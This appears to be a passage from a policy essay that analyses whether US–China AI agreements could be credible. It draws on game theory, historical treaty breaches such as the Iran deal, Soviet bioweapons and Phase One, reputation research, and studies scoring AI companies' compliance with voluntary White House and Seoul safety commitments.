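The assumption that payoffs stay stable is equally doubtful. A state with a δ of 0.8 would keep the limit while *T* was 5 but break it once *T* reached 20, perhaps because AI had become good enough to speed up its own development. If both sides knew what year this would happen, the agreement could fail much earlier. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, another textbook chapter, explains why cooperation breaks down when players know which round is the last. Both cheat in the last round because there is no later cooperation to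 lose. Since both expect this, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

Finally, the victim of a breach has to be able to retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition does not help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. A training run that gave one country lasting control over the other would also prevent retaliation, but one that gave it a six-month lead would not.

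Caring more about the future can even make war more likely. Tingley, a political scientist, finds that a higher chance of continued interaction has this effect when bargaining strength is going to shift. A state that expects to spend many years as the weaker party has more reason to fight now.

### Promises a government cannot deliver

The model also treats each country as a single player, although its government may change. According to Powell, one reason political actors cannot commit themselves is that one Congress cannot bind another. The United States joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, left it, rejoined and left again as the presidency changed hands. A treaty approved by the Senate would not necessarily have lasted longer. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without a vote in Congress.

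Xi does not face a competitive election, so a change of ruling party is less likely to end a Chinese promise. But no independent legislature could stop Xi if he changed his mind, and a successor might have different plans.

A government sometimes breaks a deal that benefits its country because doing so helps the government itself. Powell describes a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it wins a war. The faction may choose to fight even though war destroys wealth, because it prefers a larger share of a smaller total. Similarly, keeping an AI agreement might politically hurt a president who had campaigned against it, whatever officials thought of its merits.

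Agencies can undermine a promise without intending to. If the Commerce Department decided on its own when to issue the chip curbs that preceded Shenzhen, Trump's personal goodwill towards Xi did not affect the timing.

A training limit covers every company in a state, so each company that could exceed it adds to the risk of a breach. Suppose State B has ten such companies, and each has a 0.95 chance of staying under the limit for the year. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With three companies it would be 0.86. A government can improve these odds by licensing large training runs and inspecting data centres, so its counterpart should ask whether it has passed the necessary rules and hired the inspectors.

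### The American exit from the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and limit its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. Iran had to do much of its part first. It shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed about two-thirds of its installed enrichment centrifuges before the main sanctions relief began in January 2016.

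President Barack Obama's administration appeared to mean its promise in the Iran nuclear deal. But it never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and the State Department described its terms as political commitments. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". On 8 May 2018, President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and restored the sanctions.

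The two governments disagree about which of them acted in bad faith. Trump called the deal defective because its main limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. He also said Iran had lied about its past work on nuclear weapons, citing documents Israel had seized from an Iranian archive. On this account, Iran had obtained the deal dishonestly, and the United States was free to leave a non-binding arrangement that no longer served its interests.

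Iran replied that it had kept its side, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had repeatedly confirmed, and that Washington had broken both the deal and the Security Council resolution endorsing it. Iran waited a year, hoping the Europeans would make up for the lost trade. It then began to exceed the deal's limits in stages, citing a clause that let it stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned. Washington treated each step as further proof of bad faith. Britain, France and Germany regretted the American exit but rejected Iran's reading of the clause, and in January 2020 they began the deal's formal dispute procedure.

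Iran's account is stronger on the narrow question of whether it was observing the nuclear limits in May 2018. The American complaint about Iran's past weapons work had some basis, but the inspectors had already concluded in December 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. The other parties went ahead with the deal anyway.

Both sides had a commitment problem. After Iran had given up most of its uranium, the United States had more leverage and less reason to settle for the original terms. Two weeks after the US exit, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo published twelve much broader demands. The deal's American critics worried that Iran would use the years of sanctions relief to grow stronger, then expand its programme when the limits expired. Obama's sincerity could not have solved either problem. For the same reason, a Chinese negotiator considering an American promise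 about AI would need to ask what a president taking office in January 2029 might gain by dropping it.

### Reciprocity and staged steps

If the incentive to keep a promise may disappear, negotiators can try to build a better one into the agreement. The oldest method is reciprocity, or responding in kind. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Each superpower had reason to leave the other's satellites alone because attacking them would put its own at risk.

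If two states always copy each other's last move, one breach, even an accidental one, or one false alarm that provokes a response can start endless alternating retaliation. Punishing a breach for a limited number of rounds avoids that but deters less. In *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a two-round punishment requires a δ of at least about 0.62 and a three-round punishment about 0.54, compared with 0.5 if the punishment never ends. The same figures apply to the example with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. But if *T* is 20, a punishment of fewer than nine rounds cannot deter a breach however patient the states are, because the cheat gains 17 from the breach and loses only 2 in each round of punishment.

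Reciprocity also requires each side to keep some means of retaliating. Iran could respond to the sanctions because it still had centrifuges and people who knew how to run them. It dropped its limits in stages and said it would return to them if the sanctions relief resumed. This preserved some bargaining power but did not save the deal, and by April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In an AI agreement, a state that kept idle chips ready for retaliation would look very much like one preparing to cheat.

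Negotiators can also split an exchange into small steps, so that neither side has to trust the other with much. Powell describes a model in which two states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, they never fight. They may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would change it a lot. The United States could apply this to chips by approving exports in monthly batches, each conditional on evidence that China had kept its promise during the previous month.

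The losses from each step still add up. In that model, the growing state keeps taking as much as its rival will accept without fighting, so the rival can avoid war and still lose most of the territory. Twelve monthly batches also take a year, and AI developers may make the original terms obsolete in that time.

### Exit clauses

An exit clause specifies when and how a state may lawfully leave an agreement. Finke considers an agreement that caps the compute used to train a model, where no member can switch off another's chips. A state's main reason to comply would then be that a violation would damage its reputation.

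An exit clause makes governments more willing to join an agreement, since their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. It can also make cheating less likely, because a government that can leave openly has less need to break the rules in secret. But leaving lawfully harms a government's reputation less than a violation does, so the clause also makes leaving easier.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover the dangers of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

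The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

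The scenario fits outsiders better than members. A member that already had a large data centre could prepare during the four months and start its run the day after they ended. Notice would still let the others prepare their own runs, which a secret breach would not. A longer notice period would protect them better, but it would also hold a member to the cap while an outsider overtook it, and that member might cheat instead.

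The length of the agreement involves a similar trade-off. Finke points out that developers who expected the cap to lapse after five years would spend the last part of that period preparing for its end. A permanent agreement avoids this, but Fearon (1998) argues that states bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. Expecting an agreement to last makes it easier to enforce but may delay its signing. Because AI is improving so quickly, a two-year delay could do more harm than a fifth year in which developers are preparing for the cap to end.

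### Parallel measures or a verified agreement

In July 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argued that binding US–China agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible yet. He proposed a less demanding approach, "AI safety in parallel", which would avoid the commitment problem. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. The two governments would exchange information about emerging threats and ways to test for them, such as tests of whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators.

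Some of this information could also help a rival build better models. Sheehan would accept a small leak of that kind, such as a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He would not let China trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because he doubts a government can do difficult safety work well if it is only a half-hearted concession. If such a trade were all Chinese officials wanted, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

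The proposal's strength is that neither side has to wait for the other. China benefits from stopping its own models from hacking Chinese hospitals, even if American companies are careless. Events since July fit Sheehan's expectations fairly well, because the two governments have produced a dialogue, plans for an incident channel and a disputed understanding on military AI, but no binding limit.

Advocates of a verified agreement are mostly worried about measures that benefit one side only if the other takes them too, such as delaying training by a year. Finke describes developers who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down but cannot, because others would overtake them. Exchanging test methods would not prevent that. It might calm a race driven by exaggerated fears, as Sheehan hopes, but if each side learns that the other is careful and very fast, both still have a reason to hurry.

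Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that Washington could compete vigorously with Beijing and still make an "AI deal" with it. They wanted commitments that each side could verify, probably by tracking compute use. Verification would address the fear that a rival is secretly racing. But it does not reduce *T*, the payoff from a breach, and if *T* is high enough, a state might cheat openly.

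Much therefore depends on whether anyone can win a decisive lead. Brundage and Werner thought nobody could. They expected China to acquire very powerful AI sooner or later, and they noted that each tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold improvement in performance. If they are right, the temptation is closer to 5 than to 20, and a verified limit could last between fairly patient governments. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and detection would help only if the other side could respond within weeks. Nobody knows yet which view is closer to the truth, and Washington and Beijing may disagree about it.

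Sheehan regards binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach might prove insufficient, so the two camps could agree on some next steps. Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Both governments used the results to finish the verification rules for a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. In an AI version, each country could let the other's engineers try to measure the computing done in one ordinary data centre. Neither government would have to promise restraint, and both would find out whether they could check such a promise later.

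## What the past conduct of states shows

A government that cannot know what State B will want in October can still check whether B kept its earlier promises. The political scientists Renshon, Dafoe and Huth define a reputation as a belief about an actor's traits or tendencies, based on its past actions. So a state can have different reputations with different observers. The Iranian and British governments, for example, probably disagree about how reliable the United States is.

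Others expect a state with a reputation for resolve to risk war rather than back down. They expect a state with a reputation for keeping agreements to do what it promised even when it would gain by not doing so. A state can have one reputation without the other, since a country that fights over every border dispute might also break every trade deal. Someone negotiating AI governance mostly needs to know whether a counterpart keeps agreements, but scholars have mostly studied resolve, as Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler complain in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020).

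### Do governments consult the record?

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia. He drew on the psychological finding that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they like by circumstances. Observers therefore decide that a rival is resolute when it stands firm, but that it had no choice when it backs down. This means a rival can earn a reputation for resolve but rarely one for weakness, and Mercer concluded that reputations are not worth fighting for. If people judge promises in the same way, they will treat a rival's breach as proof of bad character and attribute years of compliance to a lack of opportunity to cheat.

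In research he brought together in the 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*, Daryl Press searched government archives for what leaders cited when they judged a threat. He expected them to mention the adversary's past behaviour if reputation mattered, and to discuss the military balance and what was at stake if they cared about power and interests. *The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) found that German leaders in the 1930s believed British and French threats while the Allies had the military advantage and dismissed them once Germany had it. His earlier thesis, *What causes credibility?*, examined the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet American and British officials took its threats more seriously as its power grew. The same officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations.

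Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 that Press had looked at the wrong moment. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used the other side's record to estimate what it wants, so during the crisis they discuss new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that it would negotiate over a colony rather than fight. A historian who read only the documents from after the invasion would find little sign of that reasoning.

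To test their view, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used data on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They identified states that had backed down without using force, assumed that the effect would fade over ten years, and checked whether other states then started more disputes with them. After controlling for factors such as military strength, distance and how often the state got into disputes, they found that a state that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to be challenged as one that had not backed down for ten years. States that had played no part in the first dispute were also more likely to challenge it, but only by about 60 per cent. The effect persisted after a change of leader.

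States that back down may also be weak in ways these measures miss, but the effect remained when the researchers compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. Backing down over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while backing down over something else had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect. The two sides may both be right, with the record shaping expectations before a crisis and the military balance mattering most during it.

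Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left open whether reputations for honesty and reliability work in the same way. On the security policy website War on the Rocks, they cited research showing that countries that uphold alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms.

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) examines 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty on its own, and compares how often other states ratified agreements with it before and after. The treaty's remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer in the next seven years. Non-members, who could read about the exit just as easily, did not cut back in the same way. Schmidt concludes that exits damage relations with the remaining members, which is a narrower effect than a general loss of reputation. The exiting states left lawfully, so the result may understate the reaction to a state caught cheating.

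### Easy promises and hidden breaches

Chayes and Chayes believed that states usually comply with their treaties, and they attributed most lapses to vague wording, limited capacity and changing circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds about the same small number in each district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

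States choose treaties they can keep, so their compliance matters less than a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes them depart from what they would have done anyway. In a numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. As they agree on larger cuts, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the deal. The threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Countries that can't punish each other for long will therefore sign shallow treaties and keep them.

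Cold War arms control agreements often required little of the states that signed them. The interim agreement of 1972 froze American land-based missile launchers at their existing number and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and several signatories broke its limits. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000.

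Some deep treaties have held with little provision for punishment. The START treaty of 1991, for example, cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have made such cuts anyway. That is plausible for START, but one could say the same of any deep treaty that states keep, which would make the theory very hard to disprove.

The same argument weakens the best record the United States and China have of keeping a commitment on AI. Neither government seems to have wanted software to launch its nuclear weapons, so keeping the Lima promise has probably required no sacrifice. It is therefore weak evidence of whether they would keep a training limit that they badly wanted to exceed.

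Compliance records also leave out breaches that nobody discovers. Suppose 100 states make a promise and 20 break it. If outsiders detect five of the breaches, the record shows 95 per cent compliance. If they detect only one, it shows 99 per cent. True compliance is 80 per cent in both cases, but the promise that is harder to monitor has the better record.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

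The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. Moscow was already planning the breach when it signed, so this was not a commitment problem.

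The Soviet Union's reasons for violating the Biological Weapons Convention are still unclear. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the documents on the decision remain secret, so historians depend largely on scientists who defected or later talked. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, but until 1971 American agencies fed Soviet intelligence the false story that it continued in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the story did not influence the decision. The British draft of the treaty had included on-site verification, but Washington and Moscow removed it, so its absence was not evidence of Soviet intentions in particular.

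The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them disguised as civilian institutes, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. It could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. The West learned the full scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992 (Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*).

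Suppose an analyst in 1978 thought there was an even chance that Moscow was complying. A complying state would leave no proof of a breach, and suppose a cheating state had a 0.9 chance of leaving none. The clean record would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and should have raised the analyst's estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.53.

Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev, with good reason, on missiles and Afghanistan, but Gorbachev also knew about the illegal biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed his government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and he repeatedly denied that it existed. Someone who judged his word on biological weapons by his conduct on missiles would have been badly wrong. He might have struggled to close the programme even if he had tried, because his military habitually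 lied to him and he was politically weak by then. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who had run it in their jobs.

### What China bought under the Phase One deal

On 15 January 2020 the United States and China signed a trade agreement known as Phase One. China promised to buy at least $502.4 billion of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021, $200 billion more than it would have bought at 2017 levels.

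Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, compared China's monthly purchases with the agreement's annual targets in *US-China phase one tracker* (2021). He used both Chinese customs data on imports and US Census data on exports. The two governments had opposite interests, so having both sets of records made it hard for either side to distort the count.

China ultimately bought $288.8 billion of the American exports covered by the deal, or 57 per cent of the promised total, according to *China didn't buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (The Jakarta Post, 2022). Purchases at the 2017 level would have come to $302.4 billion, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion and fell about $14 billion short of that level.

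The pandemic is an obvious but incomplete excuse. It spread just as the deal began and stopped most travel, which made up a large part of US services exports to China. Boeing also had little chance of meeting its share, because regulators had grounded its 737 MAX in 2019. Under the agreement, the two governments were to consult if an unforeseeable event delayed compliance. But according to Chinese customs figures, China's total goods imports were roughly 45 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2017, so Chinese companies were buying plenty from other countries. Tariffs that both governments had left in place were one reason not to buy American goods.

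Bown criticises the deal more than he criticises China. In *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022), he concludes that governments should not make deals that unforeseen events will prevent them from fulfilling. In May 2026 he told Semafor that the commitments had been "completely unrealistic".

If even a willing China would almost certainly have missed the target, missing it is weak evidence of bad faith. Buying none of the extra amount is stronger evidence. Suppose that, given the pandemic and the tariffs, a willing China had a 0.5 chance of buying none of it and an unwilling one had a 0.8 chance. The likelihood ratio is then 0.625, which lowers a prior of 0.6 that China was willing to about 0.48. These inputs are debatable guesses, but a negotiator who learned only that China "broke" Phase One would probably have lowered the estimate much further.

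### What Washington and Beijing say about each other

In October 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into what it called China's "apparent failure to comply" with the Phase One trade deal (USTR, *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025)). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge the following February and told Washington to "not shift blame" (Wang, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal* (2026)). Beijing had already said in an April 2025 white paper that China had honoured the agreement and the United States had not, citing American export controls among other things.

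The American complaint goes beyond trade. In September 2020 the State Department accused Xi of breaking a pledge he had made at the White House five years earlier, when he said that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. China has since put missiles and military runways there, which it describes as defensive. Americans took Xi's statement of intention as a promise. Washington also cites the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, although the two governments dispute what happened to it.

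Beijing's strongest evidence that American commitments are unreliable is that under Trump the United States has left the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the World Health Organization. The exits are undisputed, though most were lawful. China belonged to the Paris agreement, the Iran deal and the World Health Organization, so Schmidt's findings suggest that leaving those three probably hurt Chinese trust in Washington most.

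Official accusations are weak evidence by themselves, because each government had reasons to make them whether or not they were true. USTR's investigation could lead to new tariffs, which Beijing wanted to avoid. The State Department judges each year who is keeping arms control agreements, and the 2025 edition of its report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, covers America's own compliance in four of its 51 pages. A negotiator should give more weight to facts in these documents that an outsider can check, such as the import figures and the dates of the exits.

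Washington mostly fears that China will stay in an agreement without complying, while Beijing's main worry is that the United States will comply only until the next president withdraws. Inspectors could help with the first problem, but they would not stop a president from withdrawing. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told senators in March 2026 that he would seek "verifiable and enforceable" agreements (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). For Beijing, an agreement would be enforceable only if withdrawing left the United States significantly worse off too.

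### Which past promises resemble a promise about AI?

Someone who wants a base rate has to decide which past promises to count. That set of cases is the comparison class. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and left one unilaterally 572 times, by Schmidt's count. For very small classes, a common estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible rate as equally likely at the start:

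estimated rate of keeping promises = (promises kept + 1) / (promises made + 2)

The rule keeps anyone from concluding that a country always cheats because it cheated once.

| Comparison class | Cases | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications of multilateral treaties | 74,255, with 572 exits | 0.99 without an exit |
| The treaties themselves | 2,579, of which 222 had a first exit | 0.91 without an exit |
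| The Biden–Xi promise of November 2023 to hold talks on AI | 1, kept in May 2024 | 0.67 kept |
| The Phase One purchase promise | 1, missed | 0.33 kept |

The first two rows are based on the same treaty exits but differ by eight percentage points. Both are poor measures of honesty, since a state can stay in a treaty while cheating on it, as the Soviet Union did.

Suppose a negotiator sees evidence that is three times as likely if State B will keep its training limit as if it won't. A prior of 0.99 rises to 0.997, one of 0.67 rises to 0.86, and one of 0.33 rises to 0.6. The choice of class made more difference here than the evidence did. People defending a policy are therefore tempted to choose the class that suits them, citing Soviet anthrax if they are hawks or 74,255 ratifications if they are optimists.

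Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a state has several reputations. Similarly, if a teenager you have known for years builds you a terrible website, you stop trusting his programming but still let him look after your house. A state's breach of one agreement should lower trust that it will keep another only if both are burdensome to keep for similar reasons and the state values the second no more than the one it broke.

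By this test, Phase One is weak evidence of whether China would keep to a training limit. Tariffs, prices and a pandemic made the purchases difficult, while the pressure to break a training limit would come from a technical breakthrough or fear of a rival. China may also care much more about avoiding a runaway AI than about buying American goods. Phase One is more relevant to the $17 billion of farm purchases China promised in May 2026, although that target is far smaller than Phase One's.

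The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer match for a secret breach of an AI agreement. The technology had civilian uses, the state could hide the work in civilian institutes, and the treaty had no inspectors. A large training run needs far more electricity than a germ laboratory, so outsiders would find the data centre more easily, but they would still have to find out what it was computing.

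The US–China incident channel is in a different class, along with the telephone and telegraph links that rivals keep open for emergencies. Washington and Moscow have maintained a hotline since 1963, even when they trusted each other very little. A hotline costs little to run, and both sides lose if it fails. These are good reasons to expect the AI channel to stay open once it exists, but not to expect either side to report honestly on an incident that embarrasses it.

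## How AI companies have kept their promises

Companies are easier to compare with each other than states are, because many made identical promises about AI within about a year. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made the same eight commitments to the White House, and researchers later scored each company on each commitment. The researchers relied entirely on the companies' own publications, which limits what the scores can show.

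### What holds a company to its word

Suppose a company promises that before releasing any new model, it will test the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It could make that promise to a government, in a published safety policy, in a contract or under a law. The consequences of breaking the promise would differ in each case, even if the wording were identical.

Nobody can sue over a voluntary pledge to a government. The AGORA database entry *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) classes the White House commitments as enacted by the private sector. The pressure to keep such a pledge comes from the embarrassment of breaking it and from what the government might do next. When President Trump's AI task force started work in October 2026, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will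 not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

A company writes its own safety policy and can change it. American consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, and shareholders can sue over false statements. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it claims to run tests that it doesn't run, but much less risk if it openly announces that it will stop testing.

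If the company makes the promise in a contract with a hospital, the hospital can go to court or stop paying. But other people who would be harmed by an untested model usually can't enforce the contract, and the company and hospital can quietly agree to drop the clause. A duty set by law is harder to escape because the company cannot amend it. A regulator can impose a fine even if no customer relied on the promise, but the fine will deter the company only if it is large enough and someone is likely to discover the breach.

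### Sixteen companies, eight commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's fact sheet on the second group, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments "immediately". But the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that the first group's pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

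*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase required, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers independently gave all 480 scores and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. All four then discussed the rest.

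| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark or label AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour) | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
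| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3. The body of the paper gives the average as 53.3 per cent, but versions of the abstract give 52, 53 or 54.

The two figures for weight security differ because of how Palantir is scored. It mostly builds software around other companies' models, so it may have no weights of its own to protect. The average is 17 per cent if Palantir scores 0, as in the abstract, and 23 per cent if it gets full marks by default, as in the detailed tables. Neither score measures how well Palantir secures anything. Watermarking has the same problem, since companies that make no audio or images received full marks for labelling them. Half of Palantir's 14 points in the tables are for promises that didn't apply to it.

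The scope of the promises also makes compliance harder to judge. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the September text only those more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. For Microsoft, they chose Phi-4, a deliberately small model, so Microsoft could argue that the commitments never covered it.

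### Scoring one indicator

As part of the commitment on weight security, each company promised "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for noticing when an employee might be about to steal or leak a model. Under the commitment, this protection should match what the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. The researchers used a simpler test, which was whether the company implements such a programme for its models or AI services.

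Anthropic passed because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, indicated that it had an insider risk programme. OpenAI failed because the researchers found no evidence of one. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other companies, but it failed too because nothing clearly showed that it used the service to protect its own AI. Amazon failed because the researchers found nothing specific to Nova, its flagship model. Palantir again passed by default, so Anthropic was the only one of the sixteen companies to earn the point.

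By this stage, the test no longer included the word "robust" or the comparison with trade secrets. A company could get the same score for a sentence in a policy document as for a large security team with a long record of catching thieves. The researchers could hardly have done better from public documents, but Anthropic's score of 1 shows only that it described a programme, not that the programme would catch anyone.

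### Do the scores measure compliance or disclosure?

A company that monitors its staff carefully but doesn't disclose it scores 0, the same as a company that doesn't monitor them at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. They also accept that publishing too much about security could help a thief.

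How much this matters depends on the commitment. Suppose 60 companies out of 100 have an insider threat programme, and 18 of them describe it in public. Of the 40 without one, two publish something that suggests they do. A score of 1 is then good evidence of a programme, because 18 of the 20 companies that get it have one. The other 80 companies get a 0, but 42 of them also have a programme, so a 0 lowers the probability that a company has one only from 0.60 to about 0.53.

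Public reporting is different because a company cannot keep that promise in secret. Suppose again that 60 out of 100 companies comply, and that the researchers miss the reports of three of them and wrongly give credit to two of the 40 that do not comply. Of the 41 companies that score 0, only three have kept the promise, so a 0 lowers the probability that a company has complied from 0.60 to 0.07. Bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, also work badly in secret, because nobody will apply for a reward they haven't heard of. The objection therefore weakens the study's best-known finding, on weight security, but hardly applies to the low scores for bug bounties.

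The study can also be too generous, because it gave companies credit for a relevant step even if they did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Scorers gave OpenAI full marks for its bug bounty, reasoning that the programme covered problems with its models. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review written a year after the first pledges, reports that the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said the programme excluded such problems. The scorers cited an OpenAI page from 2023, so OpenAI probably hadn't changed the programme between the two assessments. The scorers and Stein-Perlman may have disagreed about which problems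 count. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was so loosely worded that a bounty excluding many model problems would arguably satisfy it.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a promise had changed a company's behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they also use this information to sell the models. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's normal business already fitted the commitments better. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same difficulty about easy treaties.

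### Later scorecards

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list overlapped with the White House's but also included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Four more companies joined later.

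Companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Outsiders could check this much more easily than a promise to run an insider threat programme, because it had a deadline and required a public document. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Some were late, including xAI, which released a draft in time for the summit and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

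*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Almost no framework set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept, or said at what level of capability the company would stop development.

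The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. The panel considers what companies do and say as well as their written policies. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall, and none scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people.

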